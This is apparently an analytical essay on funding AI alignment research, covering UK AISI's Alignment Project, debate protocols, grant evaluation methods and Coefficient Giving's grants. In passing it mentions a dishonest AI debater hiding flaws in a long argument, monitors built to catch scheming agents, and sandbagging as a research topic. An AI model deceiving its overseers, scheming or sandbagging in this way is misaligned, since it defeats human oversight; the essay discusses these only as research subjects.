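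UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* contains questions for cognitive scientists about the people who supervise AI. One is whether a person who has an AI assistant to help her rate another AI's work ignores its advice or follows it slavishly. Another is whether it helps to give more weight to raters who feel confident. *Cognitive Science* also describes an auditor who checks a long stream of AI actions, nearly all of them harmless. Staying alert in that job is difficult, and the institute wanted experiments on how to design it better.

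### One question worked through

Complexity theorists, who study how much computing or checking a problem requires, got the most precise questions. Many of these questions concern debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it, and they break the disputed claim into smaller and smaller ones until a person can judge what is left.

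A known weakness of the method is that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that the other debater can't find in any reasonable time. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving (UK AISI's chief scientist) and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules that avoid this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The rules work only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the supporting claims don't overturn the conclusion. One of the questions in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is whether they defined stability correctly.

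*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives an answer. In a version of its example, Alice claims that most of the 90 papers on a subject support some statistical method, and says that 60 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of her 60 don't. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support the method.

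Now suppose Alice says that only 46 of the 90 papers support the method. If even one of those 46 doesn't, she loses her majority, and Bob may have only a 1 in 46 chance of picking that paper.

The difference grows quickly if the argument has several levels. Say Alice's claim about each paper rests on 90 smaller claims, and each of those on 90 more. Bob picks one claim at each level, and a person judges only the last one.

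| What Alice claims at each level | Bob's chance of picking a false claim | Chance of doing so three times running | Debates needed to catch her with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90 claims are true | At least 1 in 4 | At least 1 in 64 | About 290 |
| 46 of 90 claims are true | At least 1 in 46 | At least 1 in 97,336 | About 450,000 |

Li and colleagues let Bob win outright if he can show that Alice's argument is too fragile. The 4 and the 46 are values of a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, and limiting it is equivalent to requiring stability. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better if they treat human judgment as a black box, consulting people's answers without knowing how they reach them. The 2025 definition was therefore the right one for this kind of debate. Handling more fragile arguments will require another assumption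 about the human judge.

This answers a question from the agenda but covers only part of the problem. As the institute had pointed out, most practical arguments contain at least one step on which the whole argument depends. The proof also assumes that the person judges the last claim correctly. If all the judges share the same bias, more debates won't help, and the problem is again one for cognitive scientists.

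The paper can't be credited to the Alignment Project, as its acknowledgements mention a Coefficient Giving grant and an NSF institute. Brown-Cohen, who helped devise the earlier rules and raise the question, also co-wrote the paper that answers it.

A paper by three MIT researchers is better evidence of outside interest. UK AISI's alignment team had argued that proof methods are relevant to AI safety only if they still work when they have to consult a black box, such as a person. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for methods that meet this condition without a second debater. They found one for cases where the conclusion survives a small share of wrong answers, and another for black boxes with a simple algebraic structure, which a database can have but human judgment probably doesn't.

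### The first round

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Seven in eight applicants were rejected after writing only an expression of interest. The 101 shortlisted teams each had four weeks to develop a full proposal with a member of the institute's staff, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals. The institute funded 60, or 59% of the shortlist and fewer than 8% of all applicants.

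The institute originally allowed one week to sort the expressions of interest and promised decisions by about November 2025, but it announced the winners on February 20, 2026. By then new donors had raised the total to £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000, and some came with free computing. The 60 projects are in 8 countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the British science ministry.

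One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. Part of their project is about memory. A developer can build an AI system to forget particular things, which people can't do on command, and this gives whoever writes the rules an extra way to influence the system's behaviour. The agenda's section for economists had recommended Bergemann and Morris's earlier work as a source of useful tools. The institute had evidently interested two leading researchers in a field it wanted to recruit from.

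Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce good models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein had already helped develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With the grant, the researchers will test it on larger models and examine whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions. Like the economists, they are applying a method they already had to a new problem.

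A third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio. It is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow. LawZero was set up to work on AI safety, so this grant didn't bring anyone new into the field. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Neither announcement explains what role the board played in choosing projects or how the institute dealt with this conflict of interest.

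### The second round that didn't open

In February the British government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and in March UK AISI still expected one. By August, UK AISI was saying in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, but the explanation may be money, because it also reported that the first round had awarded more than £27 million, which was everything the donors had announced.

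This matters most to people from other fields. An economist who heard about alignment through the first round and spent the spring preparing a proposal had nowhere obvious to send it. A single round can start projects, but researchers deciding whether to train students in a new subject need to know there will still be money in three years.

Published results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training and its final adjustments. OpenAI had published its own study of using it for alignment in March. The paper came out seven months after the awards, which is fast, and AI helped run the experiments. Because the work had two funders, readers cannot tell from the paper what difference either one made.

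### The companies' fund

The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and has received more than $10 million. The money came from several philanthropists and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the forum took over the fund.

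The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of grants totaling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The calls covered narrow topics, such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and the testing of AI agents. Apollo Research, for example, was funded to build monitors that can catch an agent scheming without looking inside it. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles.

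Schmidt Sciences contributed to both this fund and the Alignment Project, and has made 27 grants through its own AI safety programme. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also gave to both. Researchers who see several calls may therefore have fewer independent sources of money than it seems.

### Who applied, and what held the calls back?

None of these funders seems to have published the share of applicants who were new to AI safety. The Alignment Project's count of 466 institutions is encouraging, because it is probably far higher than the number with anyone working on alignment. But it doesn't distinguish applicants who have worked on alignment for years from those new to it. UK AISI could find out by asking applicants when they first worked on the subject. The AI Safety Fund's winners include several established safety organisations, such as Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio, as one would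 expect from narrow calls on urgent topics.

There is better evidence that money limited the number of grants. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it said its contribution would pay for more projects that had already passed review. At the average grant size, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 of the 60 funded projects. Funding the 41 shortlisted projects that missed out would have cost roughly another £18 million.

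The 41 may not all have deserved it. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many strong proposals it had. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected. They noted that the institute was raising money from them at the time, which gave it a reason to present the applications favorably. Any fund that reports overwhelming demand while seeking more donors has the same incentive.

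Reviewers may soon be scarcer than money. Language models have made it much quicker to write a plausible proposal, which should reduce the waste that Gross and Bergstrom described but gives reviewers more to read. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder and a backer of the Alignment Project, already receives very many applications to some of its programmes. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, staff will test rejecting weak applications before they reach outside experts, and more applicants will review one another's proposals. UKRI will also run AI reviewers on old applications to see whether they would have reached the same decisions.

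### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. UK AISI tests advanced AI models, including models from companies that now help fund its grants.

OpenAI said that its money would not influence the selection process. This is easy to believe for the first round, because the institute had written the agenda and experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI's contribution became public. The AI Safety Fund has less protection against such influence now that the companies' own association runs it.

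Donors can also influence a fund without choosing any projects. Musk's payment schedule, for example, favoured three-year projects in 2015. In the Alignment Project, any influence would most likely show in the scope of the agenda, which covers how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things and how to build systems that don't try to. Both questions are useful to AI companies, and researchers can study them without asking whether a company should build a particular system at all. But UK AISI may well have chosen them on their merits, because both are central to alignment.

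The pressure would be greater in a second round, because the institute would need the same companies to donate again and would know which of the first 60 projects had embarrassed them. It could reduce that pressure by asking donors to commit several years of funding before it publishes the next agenda. This would also give newcomers some assurance that the funding will last.

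## How good was the work, and would it have been done anyway?

A donor deciding whether to commit several years of funding would want to know what earlier programmes achieved. Most have published some figures, though seldom the same ones:

| Programme | Money | Applications | Awards | Share that won | Public outputs | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | About 300 | 37 | 12% | Papers | None apparent |
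| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–19 | $60,000 | 99 | 17 | 17% | Winning essays | Organisers' reasons for stopping |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 call | $16.6 million | Not published | 24 | Unknown | Names of recipients, not projects | None for this call |
| ELK prize, 2022 | $274,000 | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | 16%, or 28% with mentions | Summary of about 17 families of ideas | Organisers' comments on the entries |
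| AI Alignment Awards, 2022 | $66,000 | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | 6%, or 10% with mentions | Winning entries | Judges' comments |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $55,000 | 99 | 11 | 11% | 11 datasets and a paper | Organisers' paper, then a retest on a larger model |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 benchmark call | $25 million | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Benchmarks | Brief remarks on who uses them |
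| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023–24 | $10 million | Not published | Not published | Below 2%, according to Oxford | Papers, but no list of them | None apparent |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 | About 8% | 8 benchmarks | None apparent |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call | About $40 million planned | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Mostly still to come | None yet |
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | £27 million | Over 800 | 60 | At most 7.5% | First papers | None yet |
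| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | $132,000 | Over 100 | 8 | At most 8% | Still to come | None yet |

(The $60,000 for the AI Alignment Prize is the sum of its four rounds. LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, which doesn't match its own figures for the rounds.)

The small programmes have been more open than the large ones about how many entries they received. The five prize contests in the table paid out about $705,000 in total, and all published at least a rough number of entries. Open Philanthropy and OpenAI spent or planned to spend about $92 million through four calls, and don't seem to have published the number of applications for any of them.

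### What the ratios measure

The Alignment Research Center paid an average of about $1,390 per ELK proposal received. Its 32 main prizes, excluding honourable mentions, averaged about $7,800. The AI Alignment Prize, AI Alignment Awards and the Inverse Scaling Prize each paid between $550 and $610 per entry. UK AISI funded at most 7.5% of applications to the Alignment Project and spent about £34,000 per application received.

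None of these numbers measures the value of the work. If another 100 people had sent hopeless proposals to the Alignment Research Center, its cost per proposal would have fallen to about $920, but the center would have learned nothing more about ELK. If UK AISI had advertised more widely and received 1,600 applications, its acceptance rate would have halved, though it might have funded exactly the same projects. A low acceptance rate mostly reflects how many people wanted the money and how short the first application form was.

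A funder needs to find out at least four things: how much work came in, how good it was, whether people changed topic, and whether the problem came closer to being solved. A programme can do well on one of these and badly on the others, but nearly all the published figures measure the amount of work.

The best evidence of quality comes from work that outsiders could use or test. Outsiders retested the inverse scaling datasets on a larger model and found that most of the original trends reversed, and governments and AI companies ran Cybench on their own models. The large calls for proposals show scattered signs of quality, such as a conference award for a paper supported by a Superalignment grant. The closest thing to an overall assessment is Berger's remark that the returns to Open Philanthropy's earlier technical grants had been disappointing.

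The evidence on whether researchers changed topics is mostly anecdotal, such as the case of an astrophysicist who won an ELK prize and now works at Anthropic. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that it had seen many researchers switch into safety and produce impactful work. That may well be true, but Open Philanthropy was trying to persuade more researchers to switch.

There is least evidence that any programme brought its problem closer to a solution. The ELK prize collected strategies for an approach that the Alignment Research Center has since dropped. Snyder's proof in AI Alignment Awards made modest progress by ruling out one combination of rules for an agent that accepts being shut down. The clearest advance on a question from the Alignment Project's agenda was the proof about stable arguments in debate, but its paper credits other funders.

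### Sixty papers, forty of them free

Suppose a fund spends £27 million on 60 projects and each produces one paper. If 40 of the teams would have written theirs anyway, on university salaries or another funder's grant, the fund caused only 20 papers, at £1.35 million each. In its annual report, the fund will probably count all 60, at £450,000 each.

Even 20 could be too high or too low. It is too high if some of the 20 teams, perhaps 12, would have written a different safety paper without the grant. It is too low if the grant brought some of the 40 papers out a year earlier, which matters in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A doctoral student who learned the subject on one of the projects might also write five more papers that don't credit the fund.

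Reading the 60 papers won't show which 40 would have been written anyway. Publication dates sometimes help, as they did with the JailBreakV paper, which came out just after SafeBench opened.

Winners can also say what they would have done without a prize, as Kosoy did about the essay that the AI Alignment Prize seems to have prompted. Another winner of the same prize had worked on the winning idea on and off for months, first for an application to a research group and then as the final project for a statistics course, so that work would presumably have existed in some form anyway. Counting prizewinning essays would not distinguish between these two cases.

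### Relabelling

Researchers can often describe a project they have already planned in a funder's terms. In a University of Helsinki blog post about themed calls, Tuomas Forsberg warned that applicants are clever at framing their research to match a funder's expectations, but would like to follow their own path once they have the money. He also suspected that themes chosen from above may just lead researchers to relabel work they would have done anyway.

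Relabelling makes a call look more successful than it was. In the invented example, suppose the call was about sandbagging and only 20 of the 60 papers, the ones the fund caused, study it. The other 40 are ordinary work on testing models, but 25 of them mention sandbagging in the title or abstract because their authors wanted the grant. An evaluator who searched for the word would find 45 papers and conclude that the call had redirected three quarters of its grantees, when it had redirected only one third.

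Many American states give tax credits to "angel" investors, who put their own money into young companies. According to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell's summary of her research for NBER, the credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18% but don't appear to have created any more high-tech companies or jobs. One reason was that insiders and entrepreneurs' relatives would have taken informal stakes anyway, and began to label them as angel investments.

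Counting only the papers that acknowledge a grant can mislead evaluators in a similar way. RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* examined programmes in Norway and Switzerland that funded chosen topics. Papers that acknowledged one of these grants had a more distinctive focus. But across everything the same researchers published before, during and after the grant, their topics shifted only gradually, and about as much as those of researchers whose grants had no set topic.

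Relabelling planned work as alignment research can be honest and useful. Work on detecting unusual inputs may help with alignment even if its author hadn't heard of alignment when she planned it, and the new label may help alignment researchers find it. But the funder shouldn't claim to have caused the work.

### Comparing winners with people who nearly won

The simplest comparison is between applicants who won a grant and applicants who didn't. *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020) made this comparison for the Swiss National Science Foundation and found that winning increased the number of articles, most of all in science and engineering. This is fairer than comparing winners with researchers in general, because both groups had a research idea to submit. But reviewers try to pick the stronger applicants, and a study can adjust only for strengths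 that somebody has measured.

A near-miss study avoids much of this by comparing only applicants close to the funding line. Howell had unusually good data for one, from a US Department of Energy programme that gives research grants to small firms. In each competition, officials ranked about 11 firms without knowing how many would get money, and a separate office then decided how many to fund, usually one or two (Howell 2019, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*). If the office chose two, the second firm got up to $150,000 and the third got nothing, although officials had judged them to be almost equally good. Any large average difference that later appears between such firms, across hundreds of competitions, is probably due to the grant.

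Howell (2017) found in *Financing Innovation* that a first grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. It also raised the firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250%.

Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which achieved much less. It added about 20 weighted patents to an average of 20, while the first grant had added about 30 to an average of 12. That is about 2 weighted patents per $100,000 for the second grant and about 20 for the first. Too few firms competed for second grants to compare winners with near misses, so Howell used a simpler method that probably overstates the grants' effect, and the gap could be even wider. Almost 40% of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and those who had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The rules seem to have deterred them,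 since a firm couldn't change its business strategy or be mostly owned by investors.

Medical researchers gained far less from winning. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, from about 14 papers to about 15.

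Jacob and Lefgren measured the effect of winning a particular grant, not of having research money at all, so their result doesn't show that research money is useless in medicine. The result fits a competitive funding market, in which scientists who lose one grant can look for another. An energy start-up with no patents and no investors had fewer other sources of funding, and Howell found larger effects among young firms and those new to patenting. Each previous grant a firm had won reduced the effect on patents by about 20%.

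This probably applies to AI safety too. A professor at a well-known university who misses out on one grant can apply to several other funders, so an award to her may change little. An award may change more for a graduate student or an independent researcher, who is more like the start-up. The comparison is loose, because patents measure commercial invention and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for alignment. Still, it suggests that a funder who wants to cause new work should worry less about how prestigious its winners are.

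Howell's research with colleagues on the US Air Force raises the possibility that directed funding works less well when the problem is tightly specified. The Air Force had long asked small firms to solve such problems, such as replacing the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added competitions in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and led to more patents, while winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect on either, although the less specific topics did better.

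Open competitions attracted younger firms with less defence experience, which explains part of the result. But open awards also did more than the other kind among firms that had applied to both. Some of the advantage seems to have come from letting firms point out opportunities the Air Force hadn't noticed. An AI safety funder can't assume it would get the same result, because companies know what they can sell, while a newcomer to alignment may not know what is useful. Still, the result is a reason to leave room in a call for subjects the funder didn't choose.

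### Whether people changed topic

Researchers have studied changes of topic more directly by comparing each person's publications before and after a grant. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) used data on 10,475 British grant recipients to compare people funded to work on themes chosen by the funder with similar people who had proposed their own aims. Those funded to work on the funder's themes changed topic more, but both groups tended to drift back when the money ran out. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) found that American energy grants moved scientists' work closer to the topic of the grant. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general calls.

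*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) complicates the use of rejected applicants as a comparison group. The study followed scientists who won grants on topics a Swedish foundation had named, scientists who applied and lost, and similar scientists who never applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners and losers moved equally.

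One explanation is that writing a proposal changes what people work on. They read the literature, find collaborators and make a plan, and some then carry out the plan without the grant. If so, the Alignment Project may have steered many of the 740 or more applicants it turned down, and a near-miss study couldn't detect this because both of its groups had applied. The other explanation is that people apply when they are already moving towards a topic, in which case the call didn't change what they worked on. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which explanation is right.

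*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) adds to the evidence that researchers who change topic may do less impactful work. An evaluator should therefore measure together how good the work was and whether the researchers changed topic to do it.

### Lotteries and blind ratings

The cleanest test would be a lottery among good applications. In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand began having reviewers draw up a shortlist and then choosing winners from it at random. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the researchers for an average of just under four years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.39. The result is consistent with no effect, with the 7% increase that Jacob and Lefgren found, and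 with a substantial gain.

A lottery will reject some of the better proposals, but this wastes little if reviewers can't tell which ones those are. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* examined medical grants whose scores were in the best fifth. If one grant's papers were cited more than the median and another's were cited less, the scores would rank the two correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Reviewers could still separate very strong applications from the rest, so a funder would use them for that and fill only the last places by lottery. For example, UK AISI could have funded its 40 favourite projects outright and drawn the other 20 at random from the next 40.

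Counting papers doesn't measure their quality, because a breakthrough and a minor extension each count as one paper. To compare quality, an evaluator could mix 60 papers from funded teams with 60 on similar subjects from rejected teams, remove the names and acknowledgements, and ask experts to rate them all. Alignment is a small field, so the experts would still recognise many of the papers. Specialists from neighbouring fields would recognise fewer, but they would be worse at judging whether a result helps with alignment.

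### What AI safety funders could learn from one round

No AI safety funder seems to have published a near-miss study, the results of a funding lottery or a systematic survey of its grantees. None of the programmes in the table has a survey like the one of Covid-19 Fast Grants recipients.

UK AISI has at least raised the question in advance, by asking applicants to its Challenge Fund (a separate scheme with grants of £50,000 to £200,000) to propose "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". That might discourage a few people who already have the money from applying, but everyone else has an incentive to say that their project depends on the grant.

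A single AI safety programme is too small to detect modest effects on the number of papers. Suppose teams on the Alignment Project's shortlist publish an average of two relevant papers each over three years, with a standard deviation of two. If UK AISI compared the 60 teams it funded with the 41 it turned down, luck alone could produce a difference of 0.8 papers, or 40%. To have a fifty-fifty chance of detecting a 7% effect, it would need about 1,600 teams in each group.

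It could learn much more by emailing the 41 teams and asking whether they did the project anyway. If two thirds had gone ahead, compared with nearly all of the 60, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance and would suggest that the grants had caused roughly one project in three. The estimate would be rough, because the funded teams had stronger proposals and might have found other money more easily, but it would still be better than anything published so far about an AI safety programme.

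### The hours nobody pays for

The amounts in the table don't include the time spent by people who lost. Holden Karnofsky reported that after 10 to 15 hours on the ELK contest he wasn't clearly on track for a prize, and that he took another 10 to 15 to reach proposals good enough to win. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write the problem statement, guessed that she would have needed about 20 hours, starting from the finished document, for an even chance of winning $5,000. A software engineer who planned to take a day off for the contest also expected to spend about 20 hours on it.

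If 20 hours is typical, the 141 proposals that won nothing took about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Some people sent in more than one proposal, which would lower the total, but others gave up before submitting and don't appear in the count. One machine learning engineer had two ideas after two hours of reading and hesitated to submit them for fear of wasting the center's time. Not all of these hours were a loss to the people who spent them. Karnofsky said much of his work on the problem felt like leisure, and that he mainly wanted to understand why it was hard.

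Interviewees told Howell that applying to the Department of Energy's programme can take one or two employees two months. If every firm spent that much time, and an employee cost $8,000 a month, the 11 firms in an average competition would spend between $176,000 and $352,000 to compete for about $255,000. That is an upper estimate, since it assumes that every application took as long as the ones people complained about, and it ignores the chance of a second grant.

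The Alignment Project's short first stage avoided most of this. If an expression of interest took 8 hours and a full proposal another 80, the losing teams spent about 9,000 hours between them, worth £460,000 at £50 an hour, or less than 2% of the money awarded. If all 800 applicants had written full proposals, the losers would have spent about 65,000 hours, or 12% of the money awarded at the same hourly rate. Astralis Foundation said the first application for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its $10 million call on AI policy that closed in October 2026, should take under an hour for someone with a project in mind.

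Reviewers' hours are fewer but harder to replace, because most of the people best able to judge alignment research would otherwise be doing it. At one hour per proposal, judging the ELK contest would have taken one of the Alignment Research Center's two researchers about five weeks. According to LessWrong, the organisers' time was one of the two things that held back the AI Alignment Prize.

An evaluation would need some of the same people. If two experts both spent three hours blind-rating each of the 120 papers, the work would take 720 hours. At £100 an hour, that would cost £72,000, or about 0.3% of what the Alignment Project has awarded.

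## When is it better to build an organisation than to fund a problem?

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million commitment to Resolution, a nonprofit about a month old, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave to all technical AI safety work in 2025, when it made over 200 grants. Resolution will choose its own problems. Coefficient Giving is betting that the money will achieve more by keeping good researchers together than it would if divided among applicants to a call for proposals.

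### What an organisation adds

Researchers learn a lot that never reaches their papers, such as which experiments failed and which surprising result was only a bug. When a grant ends and the team breaks up, most of that knowledge is lost. An organisation can keep it and move the same people to a new problem without issuing a new call for proposals. When the Alignment Research Center moved on from its original approach to ELK, it could redirect its staff and keep what they had learned, but it could not do the same with most entrants to its ELK contest.

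An organisation can also provide mentors, colleagues who catch mistakes, and access to advanced models. A stipend alone provides none of these.

How much continuity is worth depends on who does the research. Suppose a newcomer needs six months to learn a subject, and anyone on a two-year grant spends the last three months looking for more money. In an organisation, she might stay six years and change problems twice, losing three months each time. Suppose also that the organisation spends a quarter of its budget on managers, recruitment and offices, while a university covers those costs for grant holders. (These numbers are invented, and universities often charge funders for some of this.)

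| | Newcomer on a grant | Specialist from a nearby field on a grant | Newcomer in an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months paid | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Learning the subject | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Looking for more money | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Changing problems | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Months of research | 15 | 21 | 60 |
| Share of paid time spent on research | 63% | 88% | 83% |
| Share after the organisation's running costs | 63% | 88% | 63% |

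A newcomer to a problem does about as much research per dollar on a grant as in an organisation, so an organisation has to make her work better, not just steadier, to justify its running costs. A specialist in a related field does best on a grant because she already knows most of what she needs. This favours requests for proposals when a problem is close to an existing field, and organisations when the problem takes years to learn.

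Funding an organisation also takes less of a funder's time than giving the same amount through many smaller grants. The average technical safety grant in 2025 was at most $785,000, so about 200 of them would equal Coefficient Giving's $160M grant to Resolution. At 40 hours each, that would be 8,000 hours of staff time, or more than four years of one person's work. The Resolution grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so it has good reason to prefer large grants.

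A misjudgment costs a funder far more when it builds an organisation than when it makes many small grants. If one of 200 equal grants is a mistake, the funder wastes half a percent of its money.

### What a call adds

Many of the people a funder would like to recruit will never join a new nonprofit. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris could take up alignment through the Alignment Project without leaving Yale and MIT. An organisation usually has to persuade such people to resign from their university, where they have a salary, students and colleagues in their own field, and can return to their old subject if the new one disappoints them.

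A call for proposals also funds more attempts. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $160 million would fund about 265 projects. If 250 of them led nowhere, the funder would still have 15 worth continuing, chosen for their results rather than a founder's reputation. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it similarly argued that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and said it wanted to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

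Calls for proposals don't depend on finding founders, and they are easy to stop because the funder can decline to offer another grant when a project ends. The staff of a 60-person organisation have a strong reason to believe that its problem still matters, and a funder who encouraged them to leave secure jobs will find it hard to refuse a renewal. Coefficient Giving warns would-be founders that they can't use growing revenue to judge whether a nonprofit's work is succeeding. Unlike a company, which eventually closes if nobody buys from it, a nonprofit can keep going for as long as its donors believe in it.

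### Funding people in biomedicine

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known study of funding people instead of projects. It compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American biomedical research charity, with scientists funded by the usual alternative, NIH grants. The institute lets the scientists it chooses decide what to study. It appointed them for five years at a time, was fairly forgiving at the first review, and phased out funding for anyone it dropped. An NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project described in advance.

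Because the institute picks outstanding scientists, Azoulay and his co-authors compared them with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, and adjusted for what both groups had published before the appointments. The institute's scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have without the appointment, and an estimated 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations.

They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than even their least cited earlier work. If the institute had merely spotted people who were about to become more successful, their failures shouldn't have increased too. The pattern is consistent with secure funding leading them to take more risks. But the study can't fully rule out good selection, or separate the effects of freedom, time, money and prestige.

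The study only partly supports building organisations. The institute formally employed these scientists, but they stayed in their university laboratories. They had the freedom of general support without anyone having to found a new organisation. A funder could copy this by giving a professor five years of flexible money for alignment research.

The institute could also choose people based on their long track records in an established science. Few alignment researchers have such a record, so a funder would make more mistakes in choosing them. A lenient first review after five years is also of limited use to a funder who thinks the most important decisions about AI may come within three years.

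### Five fellows and no full-time staff

ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) trains people for careers in AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger recalled that the funder first supported what became MATS with a $250,000 grant in 2019. It was then a side project by some students with links to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, who thought software engineers needed a summer programme to prepare them for the field. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff at the time.

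MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

These students would not have won funding through a call for solutions to a problem on the 2016 list, because they had no solution to offer. They had noticed a shortage of trained people, which affected every problem on the list. A funder might have found them through a call for training programmes. Coefficient Giving now has such a call, which according to Manifund covers training, mentorship, events and coworking spaces, with decisions promised within three months. Funders can therefore use calls to find organisations like MATS, provided they have already noticed that the field needs training.

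Berger chose MATS as his example after it had succeeded. A fair test would include every small grant that Open Philanthropy made to promising students at the time. Many of the alumni might also have entered the field without MATS, particularly since it rejects more than nine applicants in ten. Berger disclosed that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025. Still, grants of $250,000 can be worthwhile even if only a few lead to a lasting training programme.

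### Coefficient Giving changes its pace

In his March letter, Berger credited the 2025 call with helping technical safety grants to grow, but he also described a tension between expanding support for existing grantees and creating new ones. He wrote that new organisations take far more staff time per dollar at first but can bring larger benefits later. Some of Coefficient Giving's best grants had required its staff to recruit a founder before there was anything to fund. He expected some teams to focus on existing grantees and others on creating new ones, and warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026 as a result.

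By September, Coefficient Giving was on course to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and training for new people, compared with $351 million in 2025 and $168 million in 2024. It committed $352 million in August alone.

Established grantees received some of the largest awards. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, was expected to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI was to get $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving's staff had encouraged both to propose bigger plans.

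Coefficient Giving said it was hurrying mainly because it thought AI might transform the world within a few years and because it expected a wave of new donors. An organisation needs time to hire people and make plans, so money it receives now may be worth more than the same money in two years. If the new donors arrive, organisations that have already grown will be able to use the donations sooner.

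The donors might not arrive, though, because much AI safety money comes from people whose wealth depends on AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), which collects comments from people who know the field, Austin Chen asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. After such a loss, an organisation that had grown to 80 employees might suddenly have nobody to pay them, while a researcher with a two-year grant already in the bank would be safer. According to another comment, this might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

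Berger's point about staff time also needs qualifying, because some new organisations are quick to fund. Resolution took six weeks and the mathematicians' institute took 12 days. In both cases, well-known scientists came with their own plans, so the funder didn't have to find a founder. The staff work he described is needed when nobody has offered to start the organisation.

### Resolution

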